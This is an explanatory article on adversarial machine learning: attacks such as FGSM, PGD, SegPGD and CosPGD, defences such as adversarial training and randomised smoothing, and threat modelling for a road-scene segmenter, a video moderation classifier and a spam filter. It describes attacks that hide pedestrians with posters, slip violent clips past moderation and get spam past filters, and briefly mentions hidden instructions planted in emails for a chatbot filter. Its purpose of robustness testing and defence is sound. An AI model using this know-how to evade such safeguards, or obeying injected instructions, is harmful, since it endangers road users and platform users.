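# Adversarial attacks and defences for image segmentation, video classification and text models

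## From one label per image to pixels, frames and words

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake, while a person would still give it the original label. In the textbook case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, which changed the label assigned by GoogLeNet, an object-recognition network. That change corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, and a person sees no difference.

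Research on such attacks and on defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. Much of it deals with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. Many other models mark which pixels of a street scene are road and which are pedestrian, name the action in a video clip, or separate spam from legitimate mail. The attacks also work on these models, but what counts as a "small change" or an "error" depends on the task.

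Some of the earliest work on adversarial attacks concerned spam. In 2004 spammers were evading filters by adding innocent words to their emails and breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this as a game in which every change to a message has a cost for the spammer. The spammer stops once the cost exceeds the gain from getting through, since an email too garbled to sell anything is useless. They assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and studied attackers who must first reverse-engineer the classifier.

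In December 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make deep networks misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial example". Many later papers date the whole field from that result. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this the field's primary misconception and dates the start to the 2004 work on spam. Biggio had some stake in the question, having published a similar gradient-based attack in 2013. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, goes back further, to work by Kearns and Li in 1988.

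### Attacking an image classifier

To a computer an image is a long list of numbers. Write x for that list, y for the correct label, and θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does: it is near zero when the model gives y a high probability and grows as that probability falls. Training changes θ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in one line:

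max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of amounts the attacker adds to the pixels, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. Usually S contains every perturbation whose size, measured by a norm, is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers changed. A perturbation that adds 3 to one pixel and 4 to another has an ℓ∞ norm of 4, an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ0 norm of 2, so a budget means little unless the norm is stated.

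A norm is only a stand-in for the condition that a person would still give the image its original label. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) note in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that the usual norm-bounded formula does not account for an adversarial patch, a visible change of any strength confined to a small region of the image.

The cheapest way to attack the maximisation is a single step. The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues throws away everything about the gradient except its signs and moves each pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

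x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

A three-pixel image is enough to show how the attack works. A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Suppose the weights are 2, −3 and 1, the image is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2), where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the correct answer is "yes". The total is 1.2 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5, which the logistic function turns into a 62% probability of "yes". The gradient of the loss is about (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38), so darkening the first and third pixels or lightening the second raises the loss. Changing each pixel by ε = 0.1 in these directions gives (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The total is now 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the output changes to "no".

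The attack worked here more because of its direction than its size. Of the eight ways to move all three pixels by exactly 0.1, only this one changes the answer, so random noise of the same strength would usually fail. The method is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the max-norm budget raises the loss further. The total falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. With the same average absolute weight over 3,000 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.0001 would lower the total by the same amount.

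Goodfellow and colleagues thought neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave in a nearly linear way, so many tiny changes add up. Their experiments fit this explanation. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had a 99% error rate after one step with ε = 0.25. That is a large, plainly visible change on a scale from 0 to 1, but people can still read the digits, so they count as adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features of the data that do not match human perception.

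A deep network is not actually linear. Its gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can end up in a poor place. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The superscript t counts the steps, α is the step length, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under the max norm, this amounts to clipping. In the three-pixel example with α = 0.04, the first pixel would go from 0.6 to 0.56, 0.52 and then 0.48, and the projection would raise it to 0.5, the lowest value that ε = 0.1 permits. (The attack climbs the loss, but its name refers to descent because this is equivalent to descending on the loss with its sign reversed.) In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label and uses the same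 procedure to lower the loss for that label.

To test how well PGD finds the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that there might be isolated perturbations with a much higher loss that such methods seldom reach, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a hard test but has not been proven safe.

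### What the attacker knows

Everything above assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients. Real attackers rarely know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming they do tests the system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label, and must use these to work out how to change the input. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the model, since anyone attacking an animal classifier can guess that it was trained on pictures of animals. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its parameters.

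A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and uses them against the target. This can succeed because different networks often misclassify the same altered input, a pattern Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed. A universal attack uses a single precomputed perturbation that causes errors on most inputs.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Testing against such attacks is the first thing to look for in a claim of robustness. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that their inventors tested against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. All of these are evasion attacks, which alter the input to a finished model. Poisoning attacks happen earlier and tamper with the training data or with the model before anyone uses it.

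### Pixels, frames and words

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel in an image. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested networks on street scenes of 1024 by 512 pixels, each of which requires 524,288 predictions. Segmentation networks train with a separate loss at each pixel, so an attacker can average those losses and run FGSM or PGD as before. Researchers have since designed losses that suit the task better.

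An attack's success is harder to define in segmentation than in single-label classification. The network may mislabel a tenth of the pixels or nearly all of them, and the tenth may matter more if it covers the pedestrians. The attacker also has to change half a million predictions with one perturbation, and a change that raises the loss at one pixel can lower it at another.

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in either, and mIoU is the average over the classes. If a network marks 100 pixels as pedestrian, and 80 of them are among the 100 that really are pedestrian, the IoU for that class is 80/120, or about 0.67. To compare networks of unequal accuracy, Arnab and colleagues used the IoU ratio, which is the score on adversarial examples divided by the score on clean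 images. The ratio does not show the absolute scores, since a fall from 80% to 40% and a fall from 40% to 20% both give 0.5.

A video classifier usually returns one label for a whole clip, much as an image classifier does for an image, but its input has the added dimension of time. Sixteen colour frames of 112 by 112 pixels contain 602,112 numbers, four times as many as a single colour image of 224 by 224, which in principle gives an attacker more places to hide small changes. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish dense attacks, which alter every frame, from sparse ones, which alter only a few. A video attack's budget therefore has to specify how many frames the attacker may alter as well as how much each pixel may change. A change that is invisible in any still frame can also show up as flicker during playback.

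Attacks on text can't directly use the small numerical steps that work on images. An attacker can change a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61, but can't change the word "good" by one hundredth. The model converts each word into a list of numbers, and an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for that list, but a step along the gradient normally produces a list that matches no word. Attackers therefore swap, misspell, insert or delete words and check the result, sometimes using the gradient to guide the search. The search space is large, since a 20-word sentence with ten possible substitutes for each word has 1,140,000 versions in which exactly three words differ.

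Most of those versions are useless to the attacker, because the altered text must keep its meaning. Inserting "not" into a film review, for example, may reverse the verdict. A model that then changes its label is correct, so the altered review is not an adversarial example. Counting the changed words doesn't show whether the meaning is the same, so a test on text needs some other check on meaning, ideally by people.

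| Task | Attacker's goal | Permitted change | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | A wrong label for the image | Pixel changes up to ε in a stated norm | Robust accuracy: the share of images still correct under attack |
| Semantic segmentation | Wrong classes across the scene or in a chosen region | Pixel changes up to ε, with one perturbation for all predictions | mIoU under attack, alone or relative to clean images |
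| Video classification | A wrong label for the clip | Pixel changes up to ε, in every frame or in a limited number | Share of clips still correct under attack |
| Text classification | A wrong label for the text | A limited number of edits that keep the meaning | Share of texts still correct, with a check on meaning |

### Two general defences

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

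min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack described earlier, E is the average over the data, and the outer part is the search for parameters that keep the loss low even under the worst-case attack. In practice the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on them against the current model, adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered examples with their correct labels, and repeats. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about ten extra gradient computations, which makes training slow.

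The effectiveness of adversarial training depends a good deal on the strength of the inner attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on one-step examples and cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later work summarised by Arnab and colleagues found that networks trained this way remained as vulnerable to iterative attacks as ordinary ones. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD instead and reached 46% accuracy under white-box attack on CIFAR10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. They took their results as a sign that secure networks were within reach, whereas Arnab and colleagues wrote that the defence was not effective on CIFAR10. Guessing would score 10%, so the training clearly helped, but a classifier that an attacker can still defeat more than half the time is hard to call secure. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs,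 and it does not prove that a network is robust.

Randomised smoothing does yield one, of a statistical kind. It wraps an existing classifier f in a new one, g. To label an input, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker would have to move the input before the winner could change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound, above one half, on the top class's share of the vote. Then no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

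R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the prediction of g. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and can be read off a table: it is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and about 2.33 at 0.99. More noise or a more lopsided vote gives a larger radius. A slightly more general version of the formula also uses the runner-up's share, and the short form assumes the worst, that every remaining vote goes to a single rival.

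The proof finds the most fragile classifier f that gives the winning class a share p of the vote around x. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. If the attacker moves the input a distance d, its winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half exactly when d < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same vote share does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the internal structure of f. The guarantee is also tight, because no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

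Nobody can compute the vote share exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. The chance of certifying a false radius is at most 0.1%. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower bound on the share is then about 0.90, and R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

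With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 out of 255 levels to one value, or about five levels to each of 1,000 values. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the change is less than half a level per value. A change of one full level everywhere, as in the GoogLeNet example, would fall outside the certificate.

On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct predictions for 49% of images at radius 0.5, using a model that classified 67% of clean images correctly. At radius 3.0, they could certify 12%, and the model's clean accuracy was 44%. Larger radii need more noise, which destroys detail that the classifier needs, even though f is trained on noisy images. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius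 is only about 3.8σ. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on their hardware, while a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds.

The guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes within the radius. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that shifts every colour value by half its range has an ℓ2 norm of about 43, far larger than any radius in those results. Gaussian noise also cannot be added to a word, so certificates for text have to use other random changes, such as deleting or replacing words.

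## Placing a system within AI security and writing its threat model

Before testing or defending a model, its owner has to decide which attacker it faces and describe that attacker precisely enough for someone else to repeat the test. For example, a certificate against small ℓ2 changes offers little protection if the attacker puts up a poster or rewrites a sentence. AI security has several schemes for describing attackers, and although they share much, each covers something the others omit.

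### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive AI, which assigns a class or estimates a number, from generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. Segmentation, video classification and text classification are all predictive tasks, but a generative model can also do predictive work. For example, if an email service uses a chatbot to detect spam, an attacker can disguise the spam, as they might against any other classifier, and can also write instructions into the email in the hope that the chatbot follows them. Vassilev and colleagues classify such hidden instructions, known as indirect prompt injection, under generative AI, so anyone testing this filter needs both halves of the taxonomy.

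They then sort attacks on predictive AI by stage of learning. Poisoning belongs to the training stage, when an attacker may control some of the data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Evasion belongs to the deployment stage, and so do queries meant to reveal the model's design or its training data.

An attacker may aim to break availability, so that users do not get timely and reliable service; to violate integrity, so that the model gives outputs that suit the attacker; or to compromise privacy, so that information about the model or its training data leaks. Evasion violates integrity, but a crafted input can also serve a different objective. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that take the model unusually long to process, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an attack on availability. If a road-scene model labels every pixel correctly but half a second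 late, it has failed, but its mIoU would not reflect the delay.

The taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over training data, test data, the model and the source code, and the fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. Evasion requires control of test data, which are the inputs to the trained model, and many black-box attacks also require query access.

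An attacker's knowledge is separate from their capability, which is what they can change. A spammer with a stolen copy of a filter knows everything about it but can still change only the emails they send. "White-box" describes only the attacker's knowledge, so a threat model that gives no further detail leaves the attacker's capability unspecified.

Vassilev and colleagues state that this classification is independent of modality. An attack on a deployed model's integrity through its inputs gets the same entry, NISTAML.022, whether the inputs are photographs, video clips or emails. This makes systems easier to compare, since the same questions apply to all of them, but it also means that the entry does not describe how to carry out the attack or how to limit it.

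Vassilev and colleagues separately list the common modalities: images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. Under text, they report that researchers have proposed every class of attack. However, they place spam filters under cybersecurity, where attackers face practical constraints that a norm does not express. A gradient attack may find a combination of word counts and header fields that a filter would accept, but it may be impossible to write an email that has those features and still works. They report that attacks borrowed from continuous domains often produce infeasible examples of this kind. For someone testing a spam filter, the cybersecurity heading is probably more useful than the text one.

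The list sorts systems only by their input, so a segmentation network falls under the same image heading as an ordinary image classifier. Because the network makes many predictions for each image, its threat model has to specify which ones the attacker cares about.

### The attacker's steps

The US non-profit research organisation MITRE publishes *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that covers the attacker's work from start to finish. Version 2026.07 of its data file has 16 "tactics", which are the attacker's goals at various steps, such as gathering information, getting access to a model, preparing the attack or causing damage. The techniques listed under the tactics are ways of achieving these goals.

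Two techniques matter most here. "Craft Adversarial Data" (AML.T0043) covers the preparation of an altered input, and MITRE divides it into five variants:

- white-box optimisation, on the target model itself;
- black-box optimisation, through queries;
- black-box transfer, using one or more surrogates;
- manual modification, by trial and error;
- insertion of a backdoor trigger, which works together with earlier poisoning of the model.

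"Evade AI Model" (AML.T0015) covers using such an input or a deepfake to get past a model. MITRE marks both techniques as applying to predictive AI and does not divide them by modality, so the same entries cover altered pixels, frames and words. MITRE's description of adversarial data is looser than the usual definition of an adversarial example because it includes cases where the attacker does not care whether a person notices the change.

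The catalogue is most helpful for describing what happens around the model. A spammer might open an account with an email service, train a surrogate on the verdicts of the service's spam filter, write messages that evade the surrogate, and test a few by sending them to the account before starting the campaign. Vassilev and colleagues mention that researchers evaded the security company Proofpoint's email protection in roughly this way.

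Each step gives the defender a different opportunity. MITRE recommends monitoring queries to catch black-box optimisation and restricting access to the stored model to prevent white-box attacks. Neither measure does much against a transfer attack computed on a surrogate. In its "Verify Attack" entry, MITRE also points out that an attacker can test an input once on an offline copy of a model and then use it against many devices running the same model. Monitoring would be unlikely to catch this.

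### Research by modality and scenario

The US military research agency DARPA organised its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) partly by modality. According to the announcement, *Defending against adversarial artificial intelligence* (2019), the programme would start with images and move on to video, audio and systems with several sensors. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), set out a less sequential plan five days later. DARPA would test every team on still images and on the team's choice of audio or video. Other kinds of image, such as colour with depth or infrared, would follow in the second and third of the 48-month programme's three phases. DARPA did not name text as a modality, though teams could propose additional ones.

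DARPA was dissatisfied with how the field tested defences. It credited adversarial training with protecting against any attack within a chosen budget, but objected that this protection did not extend beyond the chosen way of measuring changes. It wanted evaluations built around realistic scenarios, with at least one in each phase set in the physical world. It also sensibly barred organisations selected to develop defences from evaluating them. Its decision to limit the programme to published attacks was less fortunate, because testing a new defence usually requires an attack adapted to it.

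The evaluation side of the programme produced Armory, a software testbed. Armory's *Scenarios* describes each test in a fixed format: the dataset and a baseline model, the adversary's objectives, operating environment, capabilities and resources, and the metrics. Many entries also state whether a person is watching. Typically a human operator is "either passively monitoring or not monitoring at all", which limits how conspicuous the attack may be.

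Of the three tasks, only video classification has an Armory scenario. It uses UCF101, which contains 13,320 clips showing 101 kinds of action. The attacker creates the video, so they can prepare a separate attack for each clip offline. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. The attacker may make changes that a person would miss at a quick glance or add a visible patch that doesn't look suspicious. Evaluators must use adaptive attacks.

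Armory has no scenario for semantic segmentation. The nearest is object detection in simulated driving scenes, where the attacker inserts a patch to confuse a model that detects vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The scenario counts objects the model misses separately from objects it detects where there are none, and this distinction is worth copying for segmentation. Another scenario reports a mean IoU, but for a model that tracks pedestrians through a video, so the score measures how accurately the model locates them, not how well it classifies each pixel.

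Armory has no text classification scenario either. The nearest is speech recognition, where the output is text but the attacker alters the sound. That avoids the hard part of attacking text, because Armory can simply limit how loud the added noise is.

The situation has not improved since. DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024 and gave some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, as DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported. The original Armory is now reserved for GARD's own teams. Its public successor supports image classification and object detection, according to the developer's tutorial, Two Six Labs' *Getting Started*. People testing a segmenter, a video classifier or a spam filter can use Armory's format but will have to write the scenario themselves.

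### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. The article names adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and control them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It also sorts the bodies that will assess high-risk systems partly by type of data, with one code for images and video together and another for text. A spam filter or a video moderation classifier would not normally count as high-risk, since Annex III lists neither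 use. Road vehicles have their own approval law, and the Act only requires EU lawmakers to take Article 15 into account when they write new rules under that law. Even where Article 15 applies directly, it sets no attack budget, metric or test procedure, so a provider who wants to show that its measures are appropriate still has to specify the attacker.

### Three threat models

The table shows the same five-line form filled in for three systems. The numbers are illustrative, and a real system's owner would adjust them, but each line needs to be this specific.

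| | Road-scene segmenter | Video moderation classifier | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Hide a pedestrian from the model | Get a clip of graphic violence accepted | Get a spam email into the inbox |
| Access | A full copy of the model; no access to other cars' cameras | Accept-or-remove verdicts on 500 uploads; any public model as surrogate | Inbox-or-spam verdicts on 10,000 test emails; any public model as surrogate |
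| Permitted change | One printed poster of up to 1 m², in any colours, seen from 10 to 40 metres | Up to 8 of 255 levels per pixel value in any frame, or a border covering up to 10% of the picture | Any rewording and up to 100 added words; the offer and the link must survive |
| Human observer | A driver who may see the poster but not the model's output | Viewers, and moderators who check reported clips | A recipient who never saw the original email |
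| Metric | Share of frames in which the model misses over half of the pedestrian's pixels, and the longest run of such frames | Share of violent clips accepted, with 1% of permitted clips wrongly removed | Share of spam that arrives with its offer intact, with 0.1% of legitimate mail blocked |

The road-scene attacker wants a driver-assistance system to miss a person. If the objective were only to "cause segmentation errors", a tester could claim success when the network confused grass with trees. The direction of the error also matters, because a car may hit a pedestrian the model misses but brakes unnecessarily if the model detects a pedestrian who isn't there. An attack designed to cause one of these errors may be useless for causing the other.

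This attacker has full knowledge of the model because every car of the type carries a copy, and anyone can buy a car. Few people could extract a network from a car's computer, but one person who does can test a poster on the extracted copy and then share the print file with people who lack that skill.

The attacker cannot directly alter the images inside other people's cars. If the threat model omitted this limit, a tester could alter every pixel of every frame separately, which a poster cannot do. A defender could rely on securing the cable between camera and computer, but DARPA noted in 2019 that physical attacks bypass defences that apply only to inputs already in the system.

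The form has to give the poster's size in metres, with a range of distances. If it allowed "a patch covering 5% of the image" instead, the poster's physical size would depend on its distance from the camera. In an image of 1024 by 512 pixels, a square patch of that area is about 162 pixels a side. For a camera with a 50-degree horizontal field of view, this corresponds to a poster about 1.5 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, but nearly 6 metres wide at 40 metres. A tester could therefore report a successful long-range attack without noticing that it required a poster the size of a billboard.

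The poster may be conspicuous, since a driver will take it for an advertisement and cannot see the network's output. If the form had required an imperceptible change, it would have excluded the easiest attack to carry out. The answer also depends on the vehicle, because a driverless taxi may have nobody in it to notice even a very odd poster.

mIoU would barely reflect this failure. If a network has 19 classes and its IoU for pedestrians falls from 0.80 to zero while the others stay the same, mIoU falls by only about 4 percentage points. The form therefore counts the frames in which the model misses most of the person. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so twenty missed frames in a row could be fatal even if a single one may do no harm. For this reason, the form also records how long the model keeps missing the person.

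An uploader attacking the moderation classifier benefits only if it labels a prohibited clip as allowed. Under Armory's rule that any wrong label counts, an attack that changed "beating" to "shooting" would succeed, even though the platform would remove the clip under either label. Someone who wants a rival's harmless video removed is a different attacker, whose threat model belongs on a separate form.

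The second line needs more detail than "black-box access". An attacker who sees confidence scores can tell whether each attempt came closer to success, while this uploader learns only whether the platform accepted the clip. The number of attempts also matters, and the limit of 500 assumes that the platform suspends accounts that keep uploading violent material. The form has to include the surrogate because a platform could otherwise score well merely by keeping its model secret, and a transfer attack from the surrogate removes that advantage.

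The uploader controls the whole file, so the threat model allows either faint changes throughout or a visible border. It should also specify that the budget applies to the file as uploaded and that the classifier sees the file after the platform's usual compression. A tester who feeds altered frames straight into the model may report an attack that would not work after upload. The threat model should also set the maximum size of the perturbation. One Armory scenario, for satellite and aerial images, leaves this to the evaluators' judgement, so two careful teams could get quite different results for the same model.

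Viewers must still be able to see what is happening in the altered clip, or the platform has little reason to remove it. The change can be noticeable beside the original, because moderators see only the altered version. The metric must exclude harmless uploads, because if 100 of 10,000 clips are violent and the classifier accepts all 100, its overall accuracy can still be 99%. The metric must also be measured at a fixed rate of wrongful removals, since a classifier that rejects almost everything is very hard to evade.

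The spam filter's attacker has more freedom in some respects. Test accounts cost little, so the form allows 10,000 verdicts. If the filter's code is public, a reasonable second test would be to assume the attacker has full knowledge of the filter, as Dalvi and colleagues did in 2004.

After the spammer's changes, the recipient must still be able to understand the offer and follow the link. A spammer has no reason to obey a rule such as "change at most 10% of the words", though it would make the test tidy, because nobody will compare the email with an earlier draft. The human check should therefore ask readers what the email is selling, not whether it resembles the original. The cap of 100 added words is more arbitrary. It keeps tests comparable, but an owner who sees spam padded with whole news articles should raise the cap.

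Skipping the human check can badly inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a tester alters 200 spam emails and 120 get past the filter, but readers can no longer make out the offer in 45 of those. The attack has succeeded 75 times, so its success rate is 37.5%, not 60%.

The success rate per email can also understate the danger, because a spammer can try many versions and send only the one that works. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of 20 would pass 88% of the time. A form for this attacker should therefore state whether the metric is for single emails or the best of several attempts.

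Each of these forms describes one attacker, and most systems need more than one form. For instance, a spam filter that learns from its users' reports also needs a form for spammers who file false reports to corrupt its training data.

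## Testing a segmentation model

Testing a segmentation model means looking for its worst case, the lowest score that any permitted change to the images could produce. No practical attack finds it exactly. If an attack lowers mIoU to 20%, the worst case is 20% or lower, and a better attack might reach 5% on the same model. Weak attacks therefore make models look more robust than they are, and most of the methods below were developed because an earlier test turned out to be too easy.

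### Pixel accuracy, mIoU and a bound

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels assigned the right class, so it mostly reflects large regions. Pascal VOC is a benchmark of internet photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, and background covers about 74% of its validation pixels. A program that labels every pixel as background would have 74% accuracy but an mIoU of only 3.5%, because its IoU would be 0.74 for background and zero for the other 20 classes.

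mIoU is the better score but is awkward to attack. Testers normally add up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing, so the effect of one altered image depends on all the others. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, got around this with an upper bound. For a class s, let TP be the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to s, FP the number it wrongly assigns to s, and FN the number of s pixels it misses. Then

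IoU(s) = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN) = TP / N(s)

because dropping FP from the denominator can only make the fraction larger. N(s) is the number of pixels that truly belong to the class, so the right-hand side is the model's accuracy on that class. Averaging both sides over all K classes gives

mIoU ≤ (1/K) Σ TP(s) / N(s)

The right-hand side is class-balanced accuracy, a sum over pixels in which each correct pixel of class s adds 1/(K·N(s)), whichever image it is in. An attacker can therefore lower the bound one image at a time by weighting each pixel by 1/N(s). If a dataset has a million road pixels and 10,000 pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel counts 100 times as much as a road pixel. Croce and colleagues count the pixels in the training images, so the attack uses no statistics from the test set.

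The bound can be loose. If an attack made a network predict "pedestrian" everywhere in scenes where pedestrians cover 1% of the pixels, the accuracy on pedestrians would be perfect, but their IoU would be 0.01. Such false positives lower a class's IoU without lowering its accuracy, so an attack that minimises the bound doesn't account for this effect. But if the attack brings the accuracy on every class near zero, mIoU must be near zero too.

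### Why PGD on cross-entropy misleads

The obvious attack sums the training loss over all pixels and runs PGD on the total. That loss is usually cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the pixel's true class. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size 1 − p.

Suppose the true classes of three pixels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.01. The model is confidently right about the first pixel, barely right about the second (assuming no other class reaches 0.4) and badly wrong about the third. The gradients have sizes 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99, so the pixel that is already misclassified has the most influence on the attack. PGD makes this worse by keeping only the sign of the summed gradient. Suppose that raising some value in the image would lower the true-class logits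 of the first two pixels and raise that of the third, all by the same amount. The first two pixels contribute 0.7 in favour of raising the value and the third contributes 0.99 against, so PGD lowers it. This makes the model more confident about the two pixels it classifies correctly and even less accurate on the one it already gets wrong.

The loss is just as misleading. Lowering the third pixel's correct-class probability from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the total, while lowering the first pixel's from 0.9 to 0.1 adds only 2.2. These problems don't arise with a single-label classifier, because the attack succeeds as soon as the one label is wrong.

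PGD can break a segmentation model if it runs for long enough. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, used it to attack a PSPNet, a common segmentation network, that they had adversarially trained on the road scenes of the Cityscapes benchmark. With a budget of 8/255, meaning eight of the 255 brightness levels, mIoU was 28.8% after 10 steps, 17.3% after 20, 9.3% after 40 and 4.0% after 100. Stopping at 10 steps would therefore have overstated the model's mIoU under attack by a factor of seven.

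Early tests did stop at about that point. In 2017 Arnab and colleagues used ten steps at this budget to compare eight architectures. They found that DeepLab v2, which processes the image at several scales, held up better than the more accurate PSPNet, and that attacks hurt a network of 1.5 megabytes about as much as one of 513 megabytes. These comparisons may still be right, but some of the differences could reflect how quickly each network's accuracy drops rather than how low it eventually gets. In *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023), for example, PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3, another standard network, after three steps of one attack, but less robust from five steps on.

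*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) proposed an early attack that already avoided this problem. The attack, dense adversary generation, computes the gradient at each step only from pixels that the model still labels correctly. It stops when the model mislabels every targeted pixel or when it reaches a step limit. Its weakness is that some mislabelled pixels return to the correct label once the gradient no longer includes them.

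### Changing the weights

SegPGD, the attack of Gu and colleagues, starts like dense adversary generation and ends like ordinary PGD. It multiplies the loss of correct pixels by 1 − λ and that of wrong pixels by λ, and changes λ as the attack proceeds:

λ(t) = (t − 1) / 2T

Here t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. At the first step λ is zero, so only correct pixels count. Halfway through, λ is about 0.25, so correct pixels get three times the weight of wrong ones, and by the end both count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried constant values of λ, including zero, but the changing schedule worked better, which they attribute to the pixels that drift back. Logarithmic and exponential schedules did about as well as the linear one, so the exact shape matters little.

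SegPGD treats all correct pixels alike, whether the model gives the true class 41% or 99%. CosPGD replaces the yes-or-no weight with a smooth one. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine of the angle between the model's list of class probabilities and the ideal list, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. If there are three classes and the two wrong ones share the remaining probability equally, the weights for the three example pixels are 0.997, 0.69 and 0.014. No pixel's weight jumps when its label flips, so the direction of the attack changes less from step to step. Agnihotri and colleagues found fewer reversals of direction than with PGD or SegPGD. The cosine also works for tasks where predictions aren't simply right or wrong, such as estimating how far each pixel has moved between two video frames.

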